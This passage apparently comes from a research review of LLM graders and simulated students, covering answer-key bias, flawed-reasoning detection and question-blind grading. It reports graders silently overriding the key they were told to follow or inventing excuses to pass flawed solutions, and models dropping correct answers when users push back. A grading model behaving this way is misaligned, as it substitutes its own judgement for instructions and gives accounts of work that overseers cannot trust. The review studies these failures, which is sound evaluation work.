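| gpt-oss-120b | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Results on questions from Eedi were similar. A prompt that encouraged the model to consider whether the feedback was relevant raised the highest score only to 0.14. The two Llama models scored slightly better, but mostly because they switched less often after generic feedback. They barely distinguished between advice that fit the mistake and advice that didn't.

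Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of an error as a cue to drop the role and solve the problem again. In one case, Qwen3 80B received misaligned feedback but corrected itself by explaining that absolute values can't be negative, a point that appeared only in the targeted feedback. The models most likely to switch after generic feedback also had the lowest scores, which the researchers interpret as a sign that problem-solving ability interferes with simulation. Some of that correlation is built in, because a higher rate of switching after generic feedback lowers the score by definition.

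One possible objection to the test is that the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Without the misconception, a model has little basis for judging which advice fits. Do and colleagues partly addressed this by having the model explain its wrong answer before it received feedback. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that matched the intended misconception, and their scores still stayed low. The study also has no comparison with real students. Some would surely find their own slip after hearing only that the answer was wrong, but it's hard to believe that more than nine in ten would.

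Training changed this behavior considerably. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write several thousand example replies in which the student accepts targeted feedback but otherwise sticks to the mistake, objects or is confused. Fine-tuning on these replies raised Qwen3 4B's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. Much of the improvement carried over when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other. These results, and the fine-tuned Llama model that followed students' flawed working, suggest that even small models can be trained to stick to a mistake. They don't show that the mistakes resemble those of real students.

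### Prompting and fine-tuning compared with real students

The results on that question are much worse. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write the student's next message in real conversations between tutors and middle-school students on Eedi. They compared prompted models, mostly GPT-4.1, with small Llama models fine-tuned on about 1,150 of the conversations.

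Fine-tuning worked better than prompting on most measures. The best fine-tuned model performed the same kind of action as the real student, such as answering or asking for help, in 68% of messages, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. It also came closer to the students' style, although its messages were too short, averaging 2.3 words compared with 4.1 for the real students and 10.9 for GPT-4.1 with an example conversation. The prompted models matched whether the student was right or wrong slightly more often, but only because both they and the students were usually right.

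When the real student made an error, the simulated student rarely made the same one. GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt matched the error 2.2% of the time, GPT-5 mini, which reasoned first, 0.9%, and the best fine-tuned model 8.2%. Nobody could predict a student's next mistake reliably, so the highest achievable score is well below 100%, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know what it is. But GPT-4.1 reached only 18.7% even when its prompt included a summary of the whole conversation, with information about the student's errors, so lack of information can't be the only reason for the low scores.

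### Using cycle consistency to generate better mistakes

Fine-tuning on real errors requires a collection of real errors, which is expensive. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, tried to do without one. Their method, MISTAKE, has a model invent wrong answers and the misconceptions behind them, then checks whether each leads back to the other. They call this *cycle consistency*. It works as follows:

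1. A model receives a question and its correct answer and proposes three wrong answers. For the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, where the correct answer is 27, it might propose 2, 12 and 17.
2. A second model, the misconception model, takes one of these and infers what the student must have misunderstood. For 17, it might say that the student believes the range is the largest number in the list.
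3. A third model, the student simulator, receives the question and this misconception, but not the information about which answer it came from. It reasons as that student would and picks an answer from the four options.
4. If the simulator's answer is the original 17, the example counts for more in training. If it is another wrong answer, the example keeps its ordinary weight. If it is the correct answer, the method discards the example.
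5. The researchers fine-tune the misconception model and the simulator on the results, use the improved models to generate new examples, and repeat for four rounds.

The check catches vague explanations. If the misconception for the answer 2 is that the student "does not find the largest number minus the smallest", the simulator might subtract the last number from the first and get 12. That is a reasonable mistake, but it shows that the explanation doesn't lead specifically to 2. But with only three wrong options, a vague explanation can still lead to the original answer by luck, and one that simply mentions the answer would also pass.

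All three models started as Llama 3.1 8B. Ross and Andreas tested them on Eedi questions for which teachers had written the wrong options and labeled many of the misconceptions. The simulator's accuracy at choosing the option that matches a given misconception rose from 40.8% to 44.4%, a relative improvement of 9%. The misconception model scores 1/p when the true misconception is in position p of a ranked list and 0 when it isn't in the top 25. Its score rose from 0.178 to 0.204.

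The check helped most when the researchers used it to filter proposed wrong answers. The share that matched a teacher's wrong option rose from 22.6% to 37.1% for Llama, and from 44.7% to 49.0% for GPT-4.1, which they hadn't fine-tuned. These figures don't measure how many realistic mistakes the filter removes.

The untrained models were also much worse at simulating a misconception than at solving the questions. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions but, even with the misconception in its prompt, chose the matching wrong answer only 66.3% of the time. The newer models that Yeltekin and Bauer tested did far better on programming questions, though many of those had only two options.

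### Where to get wrong answers for testing graders

Anyone who tests a grader needs a supply of wrong answers, and having a model write them is the cheapest way to get one. The results above are a reason for caution. If a model's deliberate mistakes differ from the mistakes the grader will meet in use, a good test score may not mean much. There are four main sources:

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
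|---|---|---|
| Real student work | Contains the errors people make | Experts have to label it |
| Naturally wrong model outputs | Contain the errors models make | Labels depend on a correct key or on experts |
| Rule-based misconceptions | The faulty step and its result are known exactly | Narrow and repetitive |
| Prompted errors | Cheap, and can aim at any wrong answer | May be too tidy, forced, or accidentally correct |

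*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares prompted errors with real ones. Two annotators examined 196 faulty programs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 205 by university students without knowing which were which. They took 83.7% of Claude's programs for student work and rated its errors as more plausible than the students', 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale. The researchers describe the model's errors as "functionally indistinguishable" from real ones. However, they do not report how often the annotators recognized the students' programs as student work. If the annotators attributed nearly every program to students, the 83.7% is weak evidence that they could not tell the two apart.

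As a group, Claude's errors are easy to tell apart from the students'. Faulty conditions in "if" and "while" statements made up 46.4% of Claude's errors and 24.9% of the students'. Errors that fit no single category, including programs with several faults, made up 7.1% of Claude's errors and 28.3% of the students'. Keramati and colleagues call the model an "idealized novice". Their prompt partly explains this pattern, because it required code that compiles and has exactly one logical error. But people who build test sets are likely to write similar prompts, because an answer with a single known error is easy to label. A grader that does well on such a set may still struggle with a student who makes three mistakes at once.

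The evidence doesn't support the assumption that prompted errors are always easier to detect, so test scores can't be treated as an upper limit. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that look for fabricated citations, contains both model-written entries and entries made by altering citations. GPT-5.1 scored 0.66 at detecting the model-written entries and 0.85 at detecting the altered ones. Citations are very different from mathematics, but the gap shows how much a detector's score can depend on where the errors came from.

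Rule-based errors can be realistic when the task is narrow enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested this on 100 multiplication traces in which a model had made a calculation error. The researchers cut each trace off just before the error and used their rules to generate 10,000 possible errors at that point. These included nearly all of the model's real errors. This kind of check is much harder for word problems, where the mistake can be misreading the question.

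Naturally wrong outputs avoid the problem of realism when the grader will be grading models. They are a weaker substitute for student work, since earlier research that Yeltekin and Bauer cite found that models' errors in mathematics don't match students'. Natural errors also tend to come from hard questions, which a grader with similar training may get wrong too. Someone who asks for a deliberate mistake can choose a question that the grader solves easily, so the grader could look better on prompted errors simply because the questions are easier.

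The best source of wrong answers depends on the grader's job. To find out whether an extractor substitutes its own answers, a tester needs wrong answers to questions the extractor can solve. Rule-based errors are enough for a first test, but blatant errors may trigger more corrections than subtle ones, so the measured rate may not hold for other kinds of errors. A grader that checks students' reasoning needs to be tested on real student work, and one that checks models' reasoning needs to be tested on solutions that models got wrong unintentionally, like the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labeled. If a test set has to mix sources, it makes sense to report a separate score for each.

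## How a grader's own answer changes its verdict

A grader with an answer key in its prompt may still grade by what it already knows. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with deliberately wrong keys. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the key from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The grader only had to decide whether a candidate's answer agreed with the key, so "Bing Russell" should have passed. On science questions with keys changed in this way, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%.

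### Grading against a swapped key

For each question q, the researchers had an original key rᵒ and a swapped key rˢ. They also had two candidate answers, each written out as a sentence: cᵒ gives the original answer and cˢ gives the swapped one. A grader that follows the key should reach these verdicts:

| | Candidate gives the original answer (cᵒ) | Candidate gives the swapped answer (cˢ) |
|---|---|---|
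| Original key (rᵒ) | Correct | Incorrect |
| Swapped key (rˢ) | Incorrect | Correct |

Accuracy with a given key is the share of right verdicts in its row. Over N questions,

ACCᵃ = (1/2N) Σᵢ Σ_b [the verdict on (qᵢ, rᵢᵃ, cᵢᵇ) is right],

where a and b each stand for o or s, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The *reference-polarity accuracy gap* is the accuracy a grader loses when the key changes:

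RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ.

The questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA, which cover general knowledge, SciQ, which covers science, and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. Lee and colleagues swapped the keys in two main ways. A *random swap* uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name for another's. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 makes up a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen graders judged it wrong.

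All thirteen graders, which were GPT, Llama and Qwen models, lost accuracy on SciQ with random swaps, by between 2.3 points (GPT-5) and 59.8 points (Llama 3.3 70B). The table shows seven of them. Its last two columns split the swapped-key accuracy into its two halves.

| Grader | Accuracy, original key (%) | Accuracy, swapped key (%) | Passed answers that match the swapped key (%) | Rejected answers that contradict it (%) |
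|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |

A grader that used the true answer instead of the swapped key would score 0% in both of the last columns. None of the graders did this consistently. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the answers whether they matched the swapped key or contradicted it. It seems that an answer had to agree with both the key and GPT-4o's own knowledge to pass, which no answer could do when the key was false. The thinking version of Qwen3 4B instead passed 93% of the answers that matched the key and 76% of those that contradicted it, as if agreeing with either the key or the truth were enough. Llama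 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B came closest to replacing the key with their own answer, since they passed more answers that contradicted the key than answers that matched it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't go away as models get larger, which is true of the models that answer without reasoning first. On NQ-Open with random swaps, for example, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 30.4 for the 32B version. But models trained to reason before they answer often did much better. The gap on SciQ was 49.3 points for Qwen3 30B and 13.8 for its thinking version, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either of these swaps.

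Plausible swaps caused smaller drops. GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ and 8 to 13 on the other datasets, but the Llama and Qwen models all lost fewer than 6 on those other datasets.

### Is parametric knowledge the cause?

A swapped key could lower accuracy simply because it is strange, or because the grader doesn't understand that it should follow the key. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues used the grader's own answer as the swapped key. They asked each grader the questions and kept those where its answer differed from the original key, which for GPT-4o left 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions. With the grader's answer as the new key, the gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared. The instructions and task were unchanged, so the graders were evidently able to follow a swapped key. The main difference was that the key no longer contradicted their parametric knowledge.

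This result is a little odd, though, because on these questions the original key contradicts the grader's answer. A grader that always favored its own answer should have done worse with the original key, making the gap negative, but accuracy was about the same with both keys. Perhaps graders are less sure of their answers to these questions and accept the original key once they see it. In one example, the question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original key was "separationism" and GPT-4o had answered "secularism", and a grader could easily accept either. The keys in this version were also more believable than random ones, which probably helped.

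Two other results fit the explanation better. Gaps were larger when the swapped key was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was someone obscure. A model has more information about Elizabeth II, so it can more confidently rule her out as the answer. Gaps were also small on FreshQA questions about facts that change quickly, where a model's stored knowledge is less reliable. So parametric knowledge is probably the main cause of the problem, but keys that make no sense as answers to the question also seem to cause grading errors.

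Every grading prompt in the study, including the alternatives in the appendices, contains the question, so the results don't show whether graders would follow the answer key better without the question. Removing it might not change much, because the candidate answers repeat most of it. For example, "Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book is Bing Russell" contradicts facts the grader learned in training, even when the prompt omits the question.

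### Telling the grader to follow the key

Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with better prompts for GPT-4o. In the *direct* prompt, they told it to grade only by the key and not to let outside knowledge or personal beliefs override the key. Another prompt included worked examples with swapped keys. With a third, the model reasoned in a few short steps before its verdict, and a fourth version took a majority vote over several such attempts. The table shows the gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

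| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning steps | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning steps, majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 11.8 |

The direct prompt reduced the gap from random swaps by about a third but did little to reduce the gap from plausible ones. The worked examples hardly helped, even though they showed exactly this kind of case. Reasoning steps widened the gap from random swaps on three of the four datasets, most of all on SciQ, and narrowed it on PopQA. They narrowed the gap from plausible swaps on all four.

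To see why reasoning could hurt, the researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o followed a random key under the standard prompt but not when it reasoned. In all 50, the model cited facts that contradicted the key. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then gave the verdict "Incorrect". Writing out its reasoning let the model recall the true answer, and it then graded by that answer.

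The prompt's length limit may explain why reasoning made GPT-4o worse when the models trained to reason did so well. GPT-4o could write only five short bullet points, and it takes only one to point out that a key is false. A model allowed to write more might go on to recognize that it was instructed to follow the key anyway. Training may matter more than length, however, and the study can't separate the two.

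The size of the bias a study measures also depends a lot on the wording of its basic template. The standard prompt is one that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark. With a template from an earlier paper on grading, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ rose to 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones.

### When overruling the key is right

A grader that rejects "Bing Russell" is factually correct, and real answer keys also contain mistakes, such as the faulty physics keys that Yeadon and colleagues found. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. If more than a third of the keys are faulty, a grader that follows them all will give many wrong scores.

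However, the graders in these studies weren't good at overruling a wrong key to pass candidates who gave the true answer. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected the answers that matched the false key, but it passed the original, true answer only 14.5% of the time.

Graders also seem better at ignoring a reference answer that has nothing to do with the question than one that is slightly wrong. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct reference answers so that they kept their style but reached a wrong result, and gave these to five graders on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Agreement with human experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 with correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. In a few cases, a grader noticed the error and graded correctly anyway, but mostly the edited references misled them. With references taken from a completely different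 question, agreement was 0.50. Slightly wrong references are also more likely to survive in a benchmark, because the people who build it would notice an unrelated one.

Sometimes the key is right and the grader's knowledge is out of date, or the benchmark deliberately asks about an imaginary situation. In these cases, the grader is wrong to overrule the key. Lee and colleagues found the smallest gaps for facts that change quickly, which is somewhat reassuring because a model's memory is most likely to be wrong about those facts.

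A grader that silently overrules the key also makes scores hard to interpret, because nobody can tell which answers it graded by the key and which by its own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this by requiring their human graders to grade as if the key were correct but write down any errors they found in it. This rule seems right for language models too. The people running the benchmark can then correct the key and regrade all the answers by the same standard.

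### Are newer graders more biased?

The swapped keys in Lee and colleagues' study are extreme, and the bias should be smaller in more ordinary grading. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had GPT-4o grade 50 free-text answers to questions that came with passages. Some of the passages contradicted well-known facts. GPT-4o's prompt told it not to fact-check, but its agreement with the human graders was still only 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the key was "Yes". The candidate, following its passage, said yes and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked this incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the answer with the key.

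The researchers suggest that stronger models may be more biased as graders. Their evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which they tested on answering questions but not on grading. When it had to answer from a passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. They call this the largest such gap among their six models, but their full results show a larger one for Qwen2.5 14B, which dropped from 87% to 42%.

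GPT-5.2 also made the reverse mistake. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, a plausible but contradictory passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. A grader with this weakness would accept a false key too readily. So the results give little reason to think newer graders are worse at following one, and GPT-5's scores in Lee and colleagues' study are more direct evidence that they are better.

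The study also tested a task close to answer extraction, in which the model had to copy from the passage the sentence that answered a question. Contradictions barely affected scores on this task, and some models did slightly better when the passage was implausible. Contradictions lowered scores on all the tasks that required more than copying. This suggests that a grader's knowledge interferes less with extraction than with matching. But each passage contained a clear answer, whereas the extractors that supplied their own answers often did so when a response was unclear or incomplete.

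### Grading without a key

Without an answer key, the graders in Krumdick and colleagues' study agreed well with the experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. The researchers could check this for each question because the graders had also taken the test as candidates and experts had marked their answers.

The table shows how well five graders agreed with the experts on which of two responses was correct. It splits each grader's results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly.

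| Grader | No key, answered correctly | No key, answered incorrectly | Expert key, answered correctly | Expert key, answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a key, every grader did much worse on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. These questions don't seem to be inherently harder to grade, since a correct key raised Llama's agreement on the ones it had got wrong from 0.39 to 0.92 (last column). Llama could clearly compare the two responses but had lacked the correct answer.

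A model that can answer a question may still grade responses to it poorly. Picking the better response in the pairs is easier than judging a single response, because each pair contained exactly one correct response. When GPT-4o judged single responses without an answer key, its agreement was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

It is also less clear whether the model that solves the most questions is the best grader overall. Yi 1.5 answered only 36.3% of the finance questions correctly, the fewest of the five models, but came third at judging single responses without a key, with an agreement of 0.38. When the researchers reworded the prompt, its agreement fell to 0.22 and it came last. The pattern within each model is consistent, but five models with such unstable rankings are too few to establish a correlation between models.

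The link between answering and grading may also explain part of graders' apparent favoritism toward their own work. In this study, graders passed their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses, particularly if they had no answer key or used their own answer as the key. But a grader's own wrong responses are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong responses include some to questions it can answer, which are easier for it to catch. Some difference would therefore appear even without favoritism. A fairer test would compare the grader's wrong responses with other models' wrong responses to the same questions.

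### Flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer

Knowing the answer helps a grader decide whether a final answer is correct, but it can get in the way when the task is to check the reasoning. A grader that solves the problem and finds that the answers match may not look closely at how the candidate got there. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this on 1,001 mathematics solutions that end in the right answer but have a flaw in the reasoning. They started from correct solutions to school and competition problems and introduced four kinds of flaw:

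- **Missing premise.** They deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on a number that the question doesn't give.
- **Shuffled reasoning.** They put the steps in random order, so some steps use results that come later.
- **Missing reasoning.** They deleted an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning.** Gemini 3 Flash wrote a solution that sounds academic but only asserts the answer.

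Nine models graded these solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, DeepSeek R1 to 46.3%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and o1 to 74.8%. Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems itself, and none gave full marks to more than 2.6% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

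Gemini 3 Flash had written those wrong solutions, and graders might have recognized its style. So the researchers had it write 240 more wrong solutions in the style of the correct ones. The five models they retested still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

For comparison, 195 adults in the United States solved and graded some of the easier problems. They solved 80.8% of them and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, a difference of only 6.3 points. They also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while the models marked down less than 10%. Balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of error, is 0.79 for the human graders, no more than 0.74 for GPT-5 and at least 0.87 for Fable 5. The models graded harder problems as well, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the best models no longer seem to be worse than ordinary people at this task. The models differ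 from people in being much better at solving problems than at grading solutions.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a flaw. The models caught most of the circular solutions, had more trouble with shuffled ones, and did worst when a step was missing. Teachers often accept a solution that skips a step, especially if the step is easy to fill in. The grading instructions mention logical leaps, but none of their six examples shows a missing step. The human graders, who had the same instructions, were close to chance on these solutions too. The models' trouble with shuffled solutions is a clearer failure, because one of the examples is a shuffled solution that scores 1 out of 3.

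### Solving the problem or following the steps

To find out how the graders went wrong, Sun, Yeo and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify their reasoning in two ways. One label records the method. In *independent solving*, the grader solves the problem itself and compares answers, and in *step tracing*, it goes through the candidate's steps. The other label records what the grader did about the flaw:

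- *Blind endorsement* means that it missed the flaw.
- *Forced rationalization* means that it noticed something odd but invented a reason to accept it.
- *Strict rejection* means that it found the flaw and took off marks.

Graders often solved the problem independently when a flawed solution had the right answer, but both kinds of failure, blind endorsement and forced rationalization, were also common. Forced rationalization almost disappeared when the answer was wrong. The study shows the rates for each model only in charts, but the researchers also labeled 100 cases by hand to check the classifier. They labeled 38 as independent solving and 62 as step tracing. They also labeled 23 of the same 100 cases as blind endorsements, 12 as forced rationalizations and 65 as strict rejections. These counts give a rough idea of how the failures divide, but they were not meant to estimate how often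 graders fail.

The labels are fairly unreliable. Haiku agreed with the researchers on the method in 73 of the 100 cases and on the response to the flaw in 75. It classified 17 of the 65 strict rejections as failures, so the charts may make the graders look worse than they were. Haiku's instructions also define independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the candidate's steps. A grader that solves the problem first and then checks the steps carefully doesn't fit either method, so we can't tell from the labels whether solving first is itself harmful.

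Step tracing can also fail. In one problem, Jeff has twice as many cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The circular solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that the answer must be 20. GPT-6 Astra went through the solution and gave it full marks for containing the equation t + 2t = 60, which the candidate never wrote. The candidate did state that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is a valid check of the answer, so the grader's reading wasn't completely unreasonable. But the grader supplied the derivation itself and then credited the candidate with it. This resembles auto-correction, except that the grader repaired the argument instead of the answer.

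In another example, DeepSeek R1 graded a solution to a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip. The solution never subtracts the 15 miles after the second stop. R1 identified the gap but concluded that the student must have done the subtraction "internally", because the final answer was right.

### Does the right answer cause the mistake?

A grader's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so the researchers also ran experiments on the internals of four open-weight models. As a model reads, it represents the text as sets of numbers called *activations*. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had passed, changed the final answer from N to N + 1, and recorded the model's activations at the changed answer. They then had the model read the original solution but replaced its activations at the answer with the recorded ones, a technique called *patching*. Patching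 made the model behave roughly as if the answer were wrong, although the solution's reasoning was unchanged.

Patching in all layers of the model switched between 52% and 86% of the verdicts from valid to invalid. Sun, Yeo and colleagues take this as evidence that the right answer had caused the models to overlook the flaws. The result does show that the answer affects the verdict, but even an unbiased grader would change its verdict here, because a solution with a wrong final answer should fail. To support their explanation, one would have to check whether the patched models find the original flaw or only reject the new number. The researchers report that strict rejections rose sharply after patching, but a verdict could get this label for either reason.

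In a related experiment, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe was about 89% accurate on cases where the model's own verdict was right, but worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had passed. This alone could mean that the probe had learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was sound. But a second probe, trained on data that included flawed solutions the model had passed, did little better than chance on them. This is evidence that the model had failed to detect the flaws, rather than detecting them and passing the solutions anyway.

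*Process reward models*, which are trained to score each step of a solution, have a similar weakness. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed ones with right answers. Sun, Yeo and colleagues suspect that the training labels are part of the cause. To avoid paying people to label every step, developers often have a language model continue the solution from each step many times, and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can repair a flawed step as it continues, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the students' mistakes. The flawed step then gets a good score, and the process reward model learns to accept it.

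## How to build a grader that does not see the question

A *question-blind grader* is a grader whose prompt leaves out the original question. The grader still needs something to base its grade on and instructions for responses that give no clear answer. Published designs differ on both points, and in how well they keep out the question, which many responses repeat.

### Predicting the answer with and without the question

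The sufficiency test of Yu and colleagues is partly question-blind. A program first cleans the trace by deleting the model's final answer, y, wherever that exact text occurs. A second model, the *verifier*, then predicts the answer from the cleaned trace, t′, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two predictions, ŷ(q, t′) and ŷ(t′), agree. Ideally, the test would compare the probabilities the verifier gives to every possible answer, but the companies that run the strongest models usually don't reveal these in full, so Yu and colleagues compare single predictions.

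The only real difference between the two prompts is that one includes the question. Both tell the verifier to follow the trace step by step, without assumptions or outside knowledge, and "return the answer the other model generated". If it can't, it should reply "no answer found".

Yu and colleagues used the test to study a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks a model's final answers and rewards the right ones. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. After training, sufficiency had fallen on 17 of the 40 tasks. In one of them, the model has to apply a list of operations to a matrix. Its accuracy improved, but its traces shrank to summaries of the operations without any intermediate matrices, which weren't enough to work out the final matrix.

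As the shirt example showed, a score of 0 can come from a vague trace or from a verifier that corrected a clear one. The two predictions often reveal which it was:

| Prediction from the trace alone | Prediction with the question | Score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | y | 1 | The trace leads to its answer |
| No answer | Some answer | 0 | The trace is vague, and the verifier filled the gaps from the question or solved the problem |
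| y, which is wrong | The correct answer | 0 | The trace is clear, and the verifier corrected it |
| No answer | No answer | 1 | The trace is vague, and the verifier followed its instructions |
| An answer other than y | The same answer | 1 | The trace leads to a different answer from the one the model gave |

The last two rows show a weakness of the formula, which never compares either prediction with y. One trace for Futoshiki, a number puzzle, was a single sentence saying that the player has to find the right number for each cell. A verifier that followed its prompt would reply "no answer found" both times, and the trace would score 1. But scores on this task ended up close to 0. Either the researchers counted missing answers as failures, which the formula doesn't show, or the verifier tried to solve the puzzle whenever it had the question.

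In another trace, from a task about rearranging a string of ones and zeros, the model calculates that either arrangement takes 10 swaps but then gives the minimum as −1. With −1 deleted, a verifier would probably answer 10 under both prompts, so the trace would score 1 even though its reasoning does not lead to its own answer.

Recording whether ŷ(t′) equals y would fix this. Ikram and colleagues make a similar comparison in their forward consistency test, but they leave the question visible. A combined design would mask the answer, withhold the question, and check whether the reader still arrives at y. Some sound traces would fail, because people and models often use a fact from the question without writing it down.

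The verifier's corrections may also affect another of the study's results. Sufficiency tended to rise more on tasks where accuracy rose more (rank correlation 0.57), and Yu and colleagues conclude that a model that does very well on a task generally reasons more clearly. But a model that is right more often also gives the verifier fewer mistakes to correct, so its sufficiency score could rise even if its traces were no clearer. The drops in sufficiency on 17 tasks are harder to explain this way, since training generally improved accuracy.

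To check that the results didn't depend on the verifier, the researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1-mini. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), and the average change during training did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about random errors but less so about corrections, because both verifiers are small OpenAI models that can probably solve many of the same problems. A much stronger verifier would be a better test, since it could correct more of the traces.

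Testing an explanation by what a reader can predict from it is an older idea, which researchers call *simulatability*. In 2020, Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed a version that adjusts for explanations that give the answer away. Peter Hase later helped develop the sufficiency test, which deletes the answer instead. Yu and colleagues also credit a 2024 paper in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. In education research, Ikram and colleagues point to a similar test of whether a model can tell, from feedback on a wrong multiple-choice answer, which answer the student chose.

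### Reading off a letter

In a simpler design, the grader identifies only which answer a trace reaches. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used this design to study how models respond when users push back. The researchers asked a model a question, then challenged its answer eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" After each challenge, they compared the answer the model gave with the answer its reasoning trace had reached.

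To find what each trace concluded, Li and colleagues gave a Qwen3-32B grader the trace, cut to 6,000 characters, and the list of valid answer letters. The grader had to reply with one letter, or N if the trace reached no clear conclusion. They left out the question and the answer key so that the grader would report the trace's conclusion rather than the correct answer.

They found that when Qwen3-32B first answered a question correctly and then got it wrong under pressure, the trace at the first wrong answer still reached the correct letter in about half of cases (50.7% on one set of questions and 50.0% on another). This precaution matters because a grader that solved the questions itself could produce the same result by reporting the correct letter for traces that had reached a wrong one.

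There is some evidence that the grader wasn't supplying its own answers. When the researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning stage, the same grader found the correct letter in only 12.8% and 14.6% of cases. If it had been supplying answers, it would presumably have done so here too.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o reread 260 of the traces with the same prompt. Of the 100 traces that Qwen had labeled as correct despite a wrong final answer, GPT-4o gave the same letter for 86, replied N for 13, and gave a different letter for one. Agreement on the other groups was 90% to 100%. So the labels are fairly reproducible, although some traces seem ambiguous. Neither grader had the question, so the comparison doesn't show how much withholding it changed the labels.

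A third check doesn't rely on a grader. The researchers stopped Qwen3-32B right after its trace and looked at which letter it gave the highest probability of coming next. That letter was correct in 84% of the 80 cases where the grader had read the trace as right but the final answer was wrong, and in only 1.5% of the 197 cases where the grader had read the trace as wrong but the final answer was right. The grader's readings therefore mostly agree with what the model was about to answer.

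The design has two obvious weaknesses. The grader receives the letters but not the text of the options, so if a trace names the right part of the throat without giving its letter, the grader should reply N. The researchers also don't specify which end of a long trace they cut to meet the 6,000-character limit, so the cut could remove the conclusion.

### Matching a response to the options

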